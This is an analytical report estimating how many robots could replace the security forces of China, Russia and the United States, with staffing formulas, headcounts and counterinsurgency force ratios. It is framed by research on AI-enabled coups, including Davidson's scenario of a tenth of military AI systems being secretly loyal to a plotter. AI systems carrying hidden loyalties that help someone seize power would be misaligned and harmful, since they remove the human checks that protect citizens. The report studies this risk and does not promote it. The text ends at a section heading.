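# How many robots it would take to replace a country's police and armed forces, and whether industry could build them

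## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A state's security forces are its police, its armed forces and, in many countries, paramilitary forces that stand somewhere between the two. Private guards do similar work for private employers and should be counted separately. Until very recently, people did all of this work. Now robots direct traffic at crossings in Hangzhou, armed drones fly over battlefields, and some researchers think machines could one day do the whole job. The question is how many machines China, Russia or the United States would need for that, and how long factories would take to build them.

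### Why the number matters

Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and autocrats need the army's support to carry out their policies. Machines loyal to one person would remove this check. The forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the same possibility, though its author expects that lone hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems.

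One weakness of the argument, which Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge, is that robots would not automatically be loyal to the head of state. They expect strong pressure to build military robots that obey the law, and they recommend that no single person should direct enough of them to stage a coup. But they worry that a determined leader could override such rules, especially in a crisis, when an army buys in a hurry.

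The headcount helps us estimate how long a robot force would take to build, but not whether it would be loyal, which depends on design and law. Forethought points out that building a large armed force today is slow and visible, so other people would notice a private army and stop it long before it became dangerous. If a robot force took only eighteen months to build, rather than fifteen years, courts, legislatures and rival officers would have very little time to object.

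The argument also applies to people outside the security forces. In an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where officers seized power but ended up handing it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. A ruler with a complete robot army would still depend on many people if the country's tax collectors, engineers and farmers were human. The number of machines that could replace the security forces is therefore a lower bound on the number needed to rule without anyone's cooperation.

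### Full and core replacement

Full replacement means machines take over all the work that security personnel now do, from investigating murders to repairing submarines. Core replacement is much smaller, with machines taking over only enough of that work to keep a ruler in power if human personnel refuse orders.

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told Filan he thought a tenth of a country's military AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine tenths did nothing in the confusion. He was drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup depends on which side officers expect to win. No officer wants to fight other units of the same army, so each tries to join the winning side. The plotters therefore take the radio station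 and announce that they have won, hoping that nobody will contradict them.

This reasoning works only while the other nine tenths stay passive. Davidson conceded that if two thirds of an army all know that they are on the same side, they outgun the remaining third. So no fixed share of machines guarantees a coup. The reasoning also covers only the seizure of power, which may take a day. Holding power for years against an unwilling population requires clearing crowds, staffing checkpoints and making arrests, and the number of enforcers needed for that has to be estimated from studies of occupations and policing.

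Davidson does imagine machines doing some of this work, in a scenario where a president orders drones to send home protesters whom soldiers would have left alone. China's People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has sketched a similar operation, which would be core replacement but so far exists only on paper. According to TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots*, a squad of reconnaissance drones, armoured vehicles and robot dogs would isolate and detain the organisers of an urban protest, with no human officer in the squad.

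### From posts to people

The natural unit for much security work is the post, a place or task that someone must staff for set hours, such as a checkpoint open day and night. Dolly (2025) calculates how many American police officers a post requires in *Right People, Right Place, Right Time*. An eight-hour shift every day for 52 weeks comes to 2,912 hours. An officer is paid for 2,080 hours a year but, after holidays, sickness and training, may be on duty for only about 1,600. Each shift therefore takes 1.82 officers, and the three shifts needed to staff a post day and night take 5.46.

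The relief factor is the number of people needed to keep one post staffed around the clock. It equals the 8,760 hours in a year divided by the hours each person works. The average American worker works about 1,800 hours a year, a figure Forethought uses, which gives a relief factor of just under 4.9. The calculations below assume 1,760 hours, or 220 eight-hour days, which gives almost exactly five, so 1,000 round-the-clock posts need about 5,000 people.

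### From people to machines

A first formula converts human work into a fleet:

**Fleet = H ÷ (h × p) × (1 + r)**

H is the number of hours of human work that machines take over in a year. One machine works h hours a year, which depends on its uptime, meaning the hours a day it works after time lost to charging, repair and bad weather. The machine's output per hour relative to a person's is p, so p = 1 means equal output. The reserve, r, covers machines kept ready to fill in for others.

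The same 1,000 posts require 8.76 million hours of cover a year. A machine that runs 20 hours a day provides 7,300 hours a year, so 1,200 machines can cover the posts if each does as much per hour as a guard. A 10% reserve brings the fleet to 1,320. If each machine runs only 8.5 hours a day, little more than one human shift, the fleet grows to about 3,100, including the reserve.

| Who or what staffs the 1,000 posts | Hours each delivers in a year | Number needed at equal output per hour | Number needed at half the output |
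|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,760 | about 5,000 | – |
| Machines, 20 hours' uptime | 7,300 | 1,320 | 2,640 |
| Machines, 8.5 hours' uptime | about 3,100 | about 3,100 | about 6,200 |

The substitution ratio expresses the same result per machine, as the number of full-time people whose working hours one machine in service replaces. It is about 4.1 in the favourable case and about 1.8 with 8.5 hours' uptime. In the bottom right corner of the table it falls to 0.9, so a country would need more machines than it had guards. Even if a machine does as much work per hour as a guard, the country would need more machines than guards once uptime drops below about 5.3 hours a day, counting the reserve.

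A robot's uptime is easy to overstate. The robots on police duty in Chengdu can drive themselves back to their chargers and so work around the clock, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Police Robots on Patrol in Chengdu* (2025). But Xinhua's *Robocops hit Chinese city streets* (2025) describes five robots on the city's main square that work in pairs and rotate every two to three hours. If only one pair is out at a time, each robot works two fifths of the patrol's hours, or 9.6 hours a day even if the patrol never stops.

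Machines also need support staff to operate, supervise, repair, charge and supply them. Suppose one person on duty can look after ten working machines. The 1,000 posts then need 100 support posts, or 500 people at five per post. That is nine tenths fewer than the original 5,000, which is a large saving for a finance ministry but less reassuring to a ruler who fears mutiny, because any of the 500 can still refuse orders.

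The formula fits guarding and patrol better than war. It treats hours as interchangeable, but a riot or an invasion needs every machine at once, and machines that are charging can't help. Armies also spend much of their time training and waiting. Nobody can say how many hours of "work" a tank brigade does in peacetime, so choosing a value of H for armed forces takes a good deal of judgement.

### From a fleet to yearly production

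Machines wear out, and enemies destroy them. The second formula allows for both:

**Yearly production = fleet ÷ build-up years + fleet ÷ service life + attrition**

Service life is the number of years before a machine wears out and has to be replaced. Attrition is the number of machines a force loses in a year to enemy action, sabotage or accident.

If the fleet of 1,320 is built up over five years, each machine lasts five years and 5% of the fleet is lost to attrition each year, factories must deliver 594 machines a year: 264 to build the fleet, 264 to replace worn-out machines and 66 to replace losses. This overstates the need in the early years, when the fleet is small and new, but is more accurate towards the end.

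Spreading the build-up over ten years instead of five reduces yearly production only from 594 machines to 462. Once the fleet is complete, factories must still build 330 machines a year to maintain it. Service life has a larger effect. If machines last two years rather than five, the five-year build-up requires 990 machines a year instead of 594. In a war, attrition can require more production than either the initial build-up or the replacement of worn-out machines.

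### Kinds of machine

The formulas apply to any machine, but the values of h and p depend heavily on its build. A humanoid robot has two arms and usually two legs, which suit it to stairs, doors, vehicles and tools made for people. A four-legged robot, or "robot dog", carries cameras and other sensors over steps and rubble but usually has no hands. A wheeled robot is simpler and uses less energy on flat ground, but it cannot climb stairs. Drones see far and arrive quickly because they fly, but they cannot search a suspect's pockets, and small ones have short flight times.

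No single type of robot seems likely to replace the others. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026), a white paper on China's robot industry, describes a clear division of work between industrial, wheeled or four-legged, and humanoid robots, and forecasts that several forms will coexist for a long time. A realistic fleet would therefore mix types, and each type would need its own calculation.

### What others have estimated

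Very few people have put numbers on any of this. The best-known forecast comes from Mark Milley, a retired general and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 2024 he predicted that robots and other smart machinery would make up as much as a third of the American military within 10 to 15 years (Axios, *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*). It is unclear what this would be a third of. If robots are counted alongside soldiers, an army could fulfil the forecast without dismissing anybody by buying one robot for every two soldiers. Milley added that the number of human troops would "probably be reduced", but didn't say by how much.

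General Sir Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, gave a more specific figure but was less sure of it. He suspected that the army of the 2030s might number 120,000, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?", according to The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*. Both men were guessing at the share of robots in a mixed force, and neither explained how he arrived at it.

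The closest thing to a national estimate comes from a state-funded study of China's demand for police robots, led by Li Weiqing at the People's Public Security University and described by Chen in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*. Using field data from Hangzhou, the team concluded that a typical robot could patrol 80 km of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an average officer's workload. Dividing the team's count of 1.8 million Chinese police officers by ten gives 180,000 robots, but the tenfold comparison covers only patrols and suspect checks.

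The tenfold figure might be fair for one patrol task in one city, but it would be a mistake to use it as a substitution ratio for a police force. A machine that works 20 hours a day puts in two and a half times an officer's eight-hour shift, so the other factor of four has to come from output per hour. Kilometres and identity checks are the measures on which a machine does best, and they omit work such as chasing a wanted man after a check identifies him. Chen gives no national total and adds that the authorities keep the number of robots in service mostly secret. No full estimate for any country has come to light.

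### The assumption about software

This arithmetic assumes that software will be able to do the work, and the value chosen for p reflects that assumption. If a machine cannot do a task at all, p is zero for that task, and no number of machines will be enough.

For most security work, p is still at or near zero. Hangzhou put a squad of 15 traffic robots on duty on 1 May 2026. They take over routine work while officers deal with accidents and emergencies, according to eHangzhou's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Even this narrow job took four rounds of major upgrades and more than 1,200 hours of traffic data from 28 crossings. American police use robots to find missing persons, reach barricaded suspects and, in rare instances, apply force, according to *Regulating Police Robots* (2023). Sellers do not promise much more. Troy McCanna, security chief of the robot company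 Robotic Assistance Devices, says in Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force* that robots never replace officers. PwC names data and models, rather than hardware alone, as the industry's bottleneck.

The think tank RethinkX is far more optimistic. Its essay *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) holds that a humanoid needs only a software update and the right equipment to move from warehouse work to perimeter security or combat support. The claim is about future machines, and Hangzhou's experience with a single task gives little reason to think it is true of present ones. Forethought is more cautious, saying that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks, and that the dangers it describes depend on AI much more advanced than what existed when it wrote in April 2025.

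RethinkX may still be right about the order of events, because robots can be built before the software is ready. If a country already has millions of general-purpose robots doing civilian work when software that lets them police a street becomes available, part of the build-up time in the second formula will already have passed.

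## How many people the security forces of China, Russia and the United States employ

The fleet formula starts from the hours of human work that machines would take over. No government publishes those hours, so this section uses headcounts, the nearest substitute. On the best available figures, police, paramilitary forces and active armed forces together employ about 4.5 million people in China, 2.4 million in Russia and 2.2 million in the United States. The American figure comes mainly from official counts, and the Chinese figure largely from outside estimates. The Russian figure varies by hundreds of thousands depending on whether one counts posts or the people who fill them.

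Most of the military numbers originally come from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. The institute asks every government to cooperate, and many do, but Our World in Data, which republishes the series, warns that some entries are rough estimates or are based on partial data.

### China

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, have about 2,035,000 people on active duty, including about 960,000 in the ground force, according to Defense Magazine's *China’s 2026 Defense Surge*, which cites the IISS. Reservists add around 510,000. The CIA put the active total at roughly 2 million in 2023 and estimated the People's Armed Police at 600,000 to 650,000. Both active-duty totals may come from the same Chinese statements, so their close agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right.

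For China's regular police, this report uses the figure of 1.8 million officers from Li Weiqing's study of police robots. That is 1.3 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, about half the American level, which looks low for a state that watches its citizens so closely. It is low partly because it excludes auxiliaries, who work alongside regular officers on contract and have fewer powers. The number of auxiliaries nationwide is too uncertain to put in a table, and this is the largest gap in the Chinese figures. If there were one for every regular officer, China would have 3.6 million police, and the auxiliaries alone would be nearly three times as numerous as the People's Armed Police. The totals also exclude private guards, whose number is uncertain too.

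### Russia

In July 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree raising the authorised size of Russia's armed forces to 2,426,130 people, including 1,535,000 service members, effective 1 August, according to Meduza's *Putin expands the size of Russia’s army for the sixth time* (2026). The other posts, about 891,000, are for civilian and other non-uniformed personnel, according to bne IntelliNews' *Putin expands Russian army to 2.4mn for sixth time* (2026).

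Russia probably has far fewer soldiers than its authorised number. WorldAtlas' *The Largest Armies In The World* lists 1,134,000 on active duty, about a quarter below that number. bne IntelliNews reports that Putin raised the authorised number in March and June, while recruitment has fallen below battlefield losses despite much larger signing bonuses. The army may therefore be shrinking while its authorised size grows. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's increased army size 'largely aspirational,' experts say* links the March decree to long-term reforms aimed at NATO, which would explain why the authorised number is such a poor guide to present strength.

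WorldAtlas lists another 569,000 paramilitary personnel for Russia. That figure should cover the National Guard, a full-time force for internal security, and the border troops of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency. The split between them is unclear. Russia keeps the FSB's full staffing secret, so any total probably omits many FSB officers.

Russia's police belong to the Interior Ministry, which had an authorised ceiling of 938,000 people in 2025, up from 922,000 in 2023, according to The Public. The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls for Ukraine War Veterans to Fill Russia’s Police Staffing Shortages* (2026) reports that Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev said the ministry was short of 212,000 officers in 2025. Subtracting that shortfall from the ceiling leaves about 726,000 people, but this is an estimate because the ceiling may include civilian staff whom the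 minister left out of his shortfall. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Shortage of the Police in russia Is Worsening* (2025) gives a smaller shortfall of 172,000 for November 2025, which would leave 766,000. Ukraine's figure is lower even though it is at war with Russia and has reason to exaggerate the shortage, so the two figures may cover different posts.

Russia's police shortage is growing. In 2025 the Interior Ministry lost 80,000 officers and hired 58,000, and Deputy Interior Minister Igor Zubov told the lower house of parliament that understaffing had reached 40% in some departments, according to The Moscow Times' *'Officers Are Resigning Every Day'* (2026). A ruler who is short of police has a reason to buy police robots even if the existing officers are loyal.

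### The United States

The United States had 17,541 state and local law enforcement agencies in June 2018, when the Bureau of Justice Statistics took its latest full census. They employed 787,565 full-time sworn officers, meaning officers with general powers of arrest, and 426,695 full-time civilians (Gardner and Scott, 2022, *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018*).

Newer counts are lower but less complete. The FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026) gives 751,989 full-time officers for October 2025, but agencies report to the FBI voluntarily. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026) gives about 770,000 for 2024, some 30,000 below the 2017 peak. It attributes part of the fall to changes in which agencies report. The census is old, but it covers every agency and excludes federal officers, so adding it to the federal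 count doesn't count anyone twice.

Federal agencies had another 133,798 full-time officers in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026). Customs and Border Protection employed 46,047 of them, the FBI employed 14,146, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants, employed 12,318. The count leaves out officers stationed overseas and agencies with confidential staffing, such as the Federal Air Marshal Service.

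ICE has since grown very quickly, though by less than the government claimed. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that the agency had more than 22,000 officers and agents, up from 10,000 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025* (2026). NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents* reports that federal personnel data released the same month showed only 7,114 hires of any kind since Trump's second term began. Even if all of them had been officers and nobody had left, ICE would have had about 17,000 officers. *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026) reports that the agency's whole workforce had grown by about 8,000 to 29,000 by July 2026, and that it planned to hire 5,000 more people by the end of the year.

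The Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection, reached a record 21,471 agents in June 2026 and aims for 25,000 (Fox News, *CBP touts historic milestone, pushes for even larger workforce*, 2026). Adding ICE's 8,000 to the 2023 federal count gives roughly 142,000 officers today. Some of the 8,000 have other jobs, but the total omits any growth in the Border Patrol since 2023.

WorldAtlas lists 1,315,600 Americans on active military duty and 797,200 in the reserves. The reserves include the National Guard, whose members are mostly part-time soldiers under state governors until the president calls them up. The Guard has little in common with the Russian force of the same name.

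### The headcounts in one table

| Force | People | Date | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| People's Liberation Army, active | about 2,035,000 | 2026 | Defense Magazine, citing the IISS; estimate |
| People's Armed Police | 600,000–650,000 | 2023 | CIA; estimate |
| Regular police | 1.8 million | not given | Li Weiqing's team; rounded |
| Auxiliary police | uncertain | – | – |
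| Private guards | uncertain | – | – |
| **Russia** | | | |
| Service members, authorised | 1,535,000 | August 2026 | Meduza; official decree |
| Armed forces, actual | 1,134,000 | not given | WorldAtlas; estimate |
| National Guard, border troops and other paramilitary forces | 569,000 | not given | WorldAtlas; estimate |
| Interior Ministry, authorised | 938,000 | 2025 | The Public; official ceiling |
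| Interior Ministry, vacancies | 212,000 | 2025 | The Moscow Times; minister's statement |
| FSB, apart from border troops | secret | – | – |
| **United States** | | | |
| Armed forces, active | 1,315,600 | not given | WorldAtlas; secondary source |
| National Guard and reserves | 797,200 | not given | WorldAtlas; secondary source |
| State and local sworn officers | 787,565 | June 2018 | Gardner and Scott; census, old |
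| Officers in agencies reporting to the FBI | 751,989 | October 2025 | FBI; incomplete |
| Federal officers | 133,798 | fiscal 2023 | Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison; census |
| ICE, all employees | about 29,000 | July 2026 | Berzon and Aleaziz; federal data |
| Border Patrol agents | 21,471 | June 2026 | Fox News; agency's figure |

### Combat, patrol and desk work

Robots are needed only for physical work. Software on an ordinary computer could take over rosters, payroll and case files, so the estimate of how many robots are needed should exclude these jobs. They are hard to exclude because headcounts give much more detail about who employs people than about what work they do.

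Published figures mostly divide armed forces by service. The CIA's figures for China in 2023 were about 1 million in the ground force, 250,000 in the navy and marines, 350,000 to 400,000 in the air force, 120,000 in the rocket forces and 150,000 to 175,000 in the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. The Strategic Support Force, which China has since reorganised, did the work closest to desk work and made up about 8% of the total. The ground force can't all be counted as combat troops, because it also includes drivers, cooks, mechanics and clerks.

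Russia's war in Ukraine gives a rough upper limit on the share of an army in combat roles. UNN's *Putin increased the size of the Russian army to 1.5 million* reports Putin's statement that more than 700,000 people are fighting there, about 62% of the 1,134,000 on active duty. Many of them must be driving lorries or repairing vehicles rather than shooting, so the combat share of the whole army is likely to be well under 62%, even during a major war.

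The 891,000 non-uniformed posts make up 37% of the authorised total for Russia's armed forces. The count of service members already excludes them, just as the American active-duty figure excludes defence civilians. Not all 891,000 should be assigned to software, because civilians who work for armies also build, cook and repair.

Police counts have the same problem. In the American census, civilians are 35% of full-time state and local law enforcement staff, up from 28% in 1996. The share is 22% in local police departments and 49% in sheriffs' offices. Sheriffs run many county jails, and the census counts deputies with limited or no arrest powers as civilians, so many of these civilians probably guard prisoners rather than work at desks. The 22% for local police is therefore a better guide to the share of staff who do office work.

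Sworn officers are harder to divide by duty. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison sort federal officers by their main function and find 70% in criminal investigation or enforcement, 12% in corrections and 9% in police response or patrol. State and local forces must look different, since they do most of the country's patrol and traffic work, but the censuses do not break down their officers by duty. Even that breakdown would be inexact, because one officer may have several duties. An ICE deportation officer, for example, may both arrest people and manage cases, and software could take over only the case management.

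Kolokoltsev said Russia's police shortages are worst in patrol, criminal investigation, local precincts and the units that conduct investigations and inquiries. The Ukrainian intelligence service puts the shortage at 31% in patrol and, in some regions, at up to 66% among district officers. Russia's interior ministry has drafted an order that would give police powers to personnel staff, trainers and forensic experts, among others. So it employs many people in offices and wants some of them to do police work.

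If the 22% civilian share of American local departments also applies to the Russian and Chinese police, about 160,000 of Russia's 726,000 and 400,000 of China's 1.8 million do jobs that software rather than robots would take over. The American total needs no such deduction, because it counts only sworn officers. The estimates for Russia and China rely on staffing data from a very different country and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They also leave out the paperwork that officers on the beat do themselves.

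### Three totals for each country

The first total covers only police, the second adds paramilitary forces, and the third also adds active armed forces. All three include people who do desk work. Russia's totals count the people in post rather than the number authorised. The US police figure includes state, local and federal officers. The second US total equals the first because WorldAtlas lists no American paramilitary force.

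The figures in brackets are personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. They assume populations of 1.4 billion in China, 145 million in Russia and 342 million in the United States. The US total is calculated from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which states that 328.9 million people are 96.2% of the population.

| Country | Police only | Police and paramilitary | All forces | All forces, high count |
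|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.8 million (1.3) | 2.4 million (1.7) | 4.5 million (3.2) | 6.3 million (4.5) |
| Russia | 0.73 million (5.0) | 1.3 million (8.9) | 2.4 million (17) | 3.0 million (21) |
| United States | 0.93 million (2.7) | 0.93 million (2.7) | 2.2 million (6.6) | 3.0 million (8.9) |

The high count assumes that China has one auxiliary for every regular officer and that Russia has filled every authorised police and military post. For the United States, it adds the National Guard and reserves.

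Russia has about five times as many police and paramilitary personnel per inhabitant as China. Some of that difference is real, but some arises because the Chinese figure omits auxiliaries and the Russian figure includes office staff. The ranking by absolute numbers is more robust. China has the largest forces on any of these counts, although it has the fewest personnel per inhabitant.

The United States also differs in who commands its forces. A president commands the active forces and the roughly 142,000 federal officers, but the other 790,000 officers answer to states, counties and cities. Only 80 of their 17,541 agencies have 1,000 or more officers, and those 80 employ 29% of the total. A president who wanted to replace the police with machines would have to override thousands of local governments, or build a separate federal force and leave the local police in place.

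### Hours, idle capacity and need

Even a perfect headcount would not measure the hours worked. Berzon and Aleaziz report that ICE agents have been under pressure to work seven days a week, and La Nación's *Deportaciones masivas* reports that the agency's monthly arrests rose from 43,900 in June 2026 to 50,925 in August. Most of this 16% increase probably came from longer hours and reassigned agents rather than new recruits. But nearly 7,500 people whom ICE took on last year can work only on a limited basis while they wait for full background checks, and a headcount includes them as if they worked without limits.

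Armed forces also have a lot of idle capacity. American reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 38 days. If a full-time soldier works 220 days a year, 797,200 reservists supply the hours of roughly 140,000 full-time soldiers, not counting the extra days served by those on longer duty. In a war, all the reservists might be needed at once.

Headcounts are an even weaker guide to how many people a state needs. Russia's police operate with more than a fifth of their posts empty, though evidently not well. In the United States, the number of officers per 1,000 serious crimes rose from 30 in 1980 to 107 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, because crime fell and police forces did not shrink with it. Staffing also varies widely between states. In 2018, Louisiana had 386 sworn state and local officers per 100,000 residents, while Washington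 state had 155. If Washington's ratio applied nationwide, the United States would need about 530,000 state and local officers instead of 790,000, and a robot force matching today's headcount would be about 50% larger than one matching Washington's ratio.

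## How many enforcers a state needs: studies of occupations, policing and coups

Most research on how many enforcers a state needs comes from military analysts studying how many troops it takes to keep order in an occupied or rebellious country. They usually measure this by the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, and the figure they cite most often is 20. China would need 28 million people to reach it, about six times the combined size of its police, paramilitary forces and armed forces. Studies of coups, however, include governments that fell to fewer than a hundred soldiers. An estimate for core replacement has to account for both findings.

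### Where the figure of 20 per 1,000 came from

Most writers trace the figure to James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American think tank RAND. His *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) argued that the force needed to keep order depends on the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas. Only a minority of the troops hunt guerrillas. The rest protect the population and cut the guerrillas off from their supporters, and that work grows with the population. He illustrated the point with six operations and, for comparison, ordinary policing in the United States.

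| Case | Security personnel | Per 1,000 inhabitants | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1993 | sworn police officers | 2.3 | Ordinary policing |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | one constable per 450 civilians | 2.2 | Kept public order and controlled the black market |
| Cambodia, UN mission | about 20,000 | 2.2 | Supervised a ceasefire and an election |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | about 115,000 | 5.7 | Fought Sikh militants, with hundreds of disappearances and summary executions |
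| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 6.6 | Separated the two sides in a looming civil war |
| Malaya, 1952 | over 111,000 | about 20 | Fought a communist insurgency |
| Northern Ireland | about 32,000 | about 20 | Contained an armed conflict for more than 25 years |

The ratios depend heavily on who is counted. The Cambodian figure leaves out about 60,000 local police whom the UN supervised, and counting them would raise it to almost nine per 1,000. Malaya had a Home Guard of 210,000, which would raise its ratio from 20 to 58 per 1,000 if included, although not all its members were armed or active at once. China's uncounted police auxiliaries pose the same problem.

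Forces with the same ratio to population can also get very different results. The American constables in Germany and the UN force in Cambodia both had 2.2 people per 1,000 inhabitants. Germany had surrendered, and the constables were adequate for their limited job. In Cambodia, where armed factions remained, Quinlivan thought the UN could not plausibly coerce or protect anybody.

Quinlivan set no minimum. He called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", noted that not all of them were victories, and treated numbers as necessary but not sufficient. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, a survey of the research, writes that Quinlivan looked at 13 cases and concluded that success required 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, but Quinlivan's article doesn't claim that.

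The figure became influential because of the Iraq war. Before the invasion in 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand American troops. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz publicly rejected the estimate. The insurgency that followed seemed to prove Shinseki and Quinlivan right, and the army endorsed Quinlivan's measure in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual.

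The joint manual of 2009 still treated troops per inhabitant as a useful measure but omitted the figure of 20, and the revisions of 2013 and 2014 contained no benchmark. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), closer studies during the 2000s probably led to the change. McGrath's *Troop Density* analysed seven military operations and found that the figure rested on some questionable assumptions.

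### Is there a threshold?

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested the figure in 2011 using a dataset of 173 insurgencies since the First World War, to which he added his own research on troop numbers, population and area. According to Woodford, he found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000 and no correlation between success and the total number of troops. Governments won more often when they had more troops per inhabitant in the area where they were fighting, but the effect was small. In Friedman's model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent.

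Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, found more support for the old figure. In 2010 they estimated that 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 inhabitants gave a 50–60% chance of success. The chance was much lower with fewer than 15 troops per 1,000 and exceeded 75% with more than 40. But they got this result only after limiting each campaign to the area where there was fighting and re-scoring the outcomes of several cases. The US Army's Center for Army Analysis put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, with more needed as violence rises. Three of the seven statistical studies compared in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) found no meaningful relationship between troops per inhabitant and outcome.

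Troops per insurgent may be a better measure. The Dupuy Institute collected data on 109 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. Against popular revolts, however, they won only three quarters of the time at that ratio, half the time between six and ten to one, and never at five to one or less. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory found a much weaker effect, with a 47% chance of success at ten to one and 77% at a hundred to one. Woodford, who is associated with the Dupuy Institute, defends this kind of ratio against the objection that nobody really knows how many insurgents there are. He argues that the pattern would remain even if every count were wrong by a factor of two.

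By this measure, the number of enforcers a state needs depends on how many people rebel. Suppose one inhabitant in 1,000 joins a revolt and the government wants ten enforcers for each rebel. China would need 14 million, the United States 3.4 million and Russia about 1.5 million. If only one inhabitant in 10,000 joins, each country's existing police alone would be enough. Nobody can predict the size of a revolt, or therefore the force required, to within a factor of ten.

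The studies may also understate how much troop numbers help, because governments tend to send more troops to campaigns that are going badly, which makes large forces more common in hard wars. On the other hand, a ruler at home probably needs fewer people than a foreign occupier. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that domestic campaigns need a lower density of troops than expeditions abroad, and other American military research suggests that the total needed falls as the share of local personnel rises. It isn't obvious whether robots would be more like local or foreign forces. A robot can store the face of every wanted person, but residents may be even less willing to confide in it than in a foreign soldier.

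### The ratios applied to China, Russia and the United States

The table uses the same populations as the headcounts.

| Force | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 per 1,000, as in occupied Germany | 3.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.8 million |
| 5.7 per 1,000, as in Punjab | 8.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 20 per 1,000, as in Malaya and Northern Ireland | 28 million | 2.9 million | 6.8 million |
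| Police and paramilitary forces today | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | 0.9 million |
| All security forces today | 4.5 million | 2.4 million | 2.2 million |

None of the three countries reaches 20 per 1,000. China has about a sixth of the required number and the United States about a third. Russia comes closest, with 17 per 1,000, but according to Putin more than 700,000 of its troops are in Ukraine. Without them it has about 12 per 1,000 to keep order at home.

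China is the best evidence in the table that a government can stay in power with fewer than 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants. Excluding auxiliaries, it has fewer police and paramilitary personnel per inhabitant than the Americans had constables in defeated Germany. Its government survives because most people obey most of the time, for reasons that include habit, prosperity and the expectation that others will obey too. The figure of 20 applies only to societies with armed opposition.

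Quinlivan's ratios count everybody in the force, including people who are asleep or on leave. With a relief factor of about five, 20 people per 1,000 inhabitants can keep only about four on duty at a time. Armies abroad also have to rotate their troops, and Quinlivan calculates that an army needs three soldiers for each one in the field to give them even 12 months between six-month tours. Machines would need time for repairs but not for family life or retraining, so any conversion of these ratios into numbers of machines should start from the hours of duty the force provides.

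### Xinjiang, East Germany and the effect of surveillance

States police some regions much more densely than their national averages suggest. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted official job advertisements in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and found roughly 90,000 security posts advertised in the year after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary. Xinjiang had about 24 million inhabitants, so this was nearly four new posts per 1,000 people, almost three times China's national ratio of regular police. The count measures how many extra staff the authorities wanted rather than the size of the force, since many of the posts were for auxiliaries and some may not have been filled.

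Recruitment grew as the authorities installed cameras, checkpoints and databases, although one might expect this technology to save labour. Software could flag more suspects than officers would have found unaided, and officers then had to stop, question and detain them. They also had to staff thousands of new street-corner police stations.

The Xinjiang case counts against the idea that a state can automate surveillance and then dismiss its enforcers. It doesn't prove that surveillance raises the demand for police, because Xinjiang's government was also detaining people on a huge scale, which takes many officers with or without cameras. Without the software, the government might have hired even more.

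East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million inhabitants, or between five and six per 1,000, not counting the ordinary police and the army. Historians usually put the number of informants at between 170,000 and 190,000, for a total of 16 or 17 per 1,000. Most surveillance was done by hand, and many of these people opened letters, listened to telephone calls and wrote reports. Software could now do much of that work, so a modern Stasi could probably manage with fewer people for surveillance, but it would need just as many people or machines to make arrests.

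The Stasi's size did not save the regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces that had assembled in the city let them pass. Nobody knows whether the forces would have obeyed an order to shoot.

### Why coups succeed with so few soldiers

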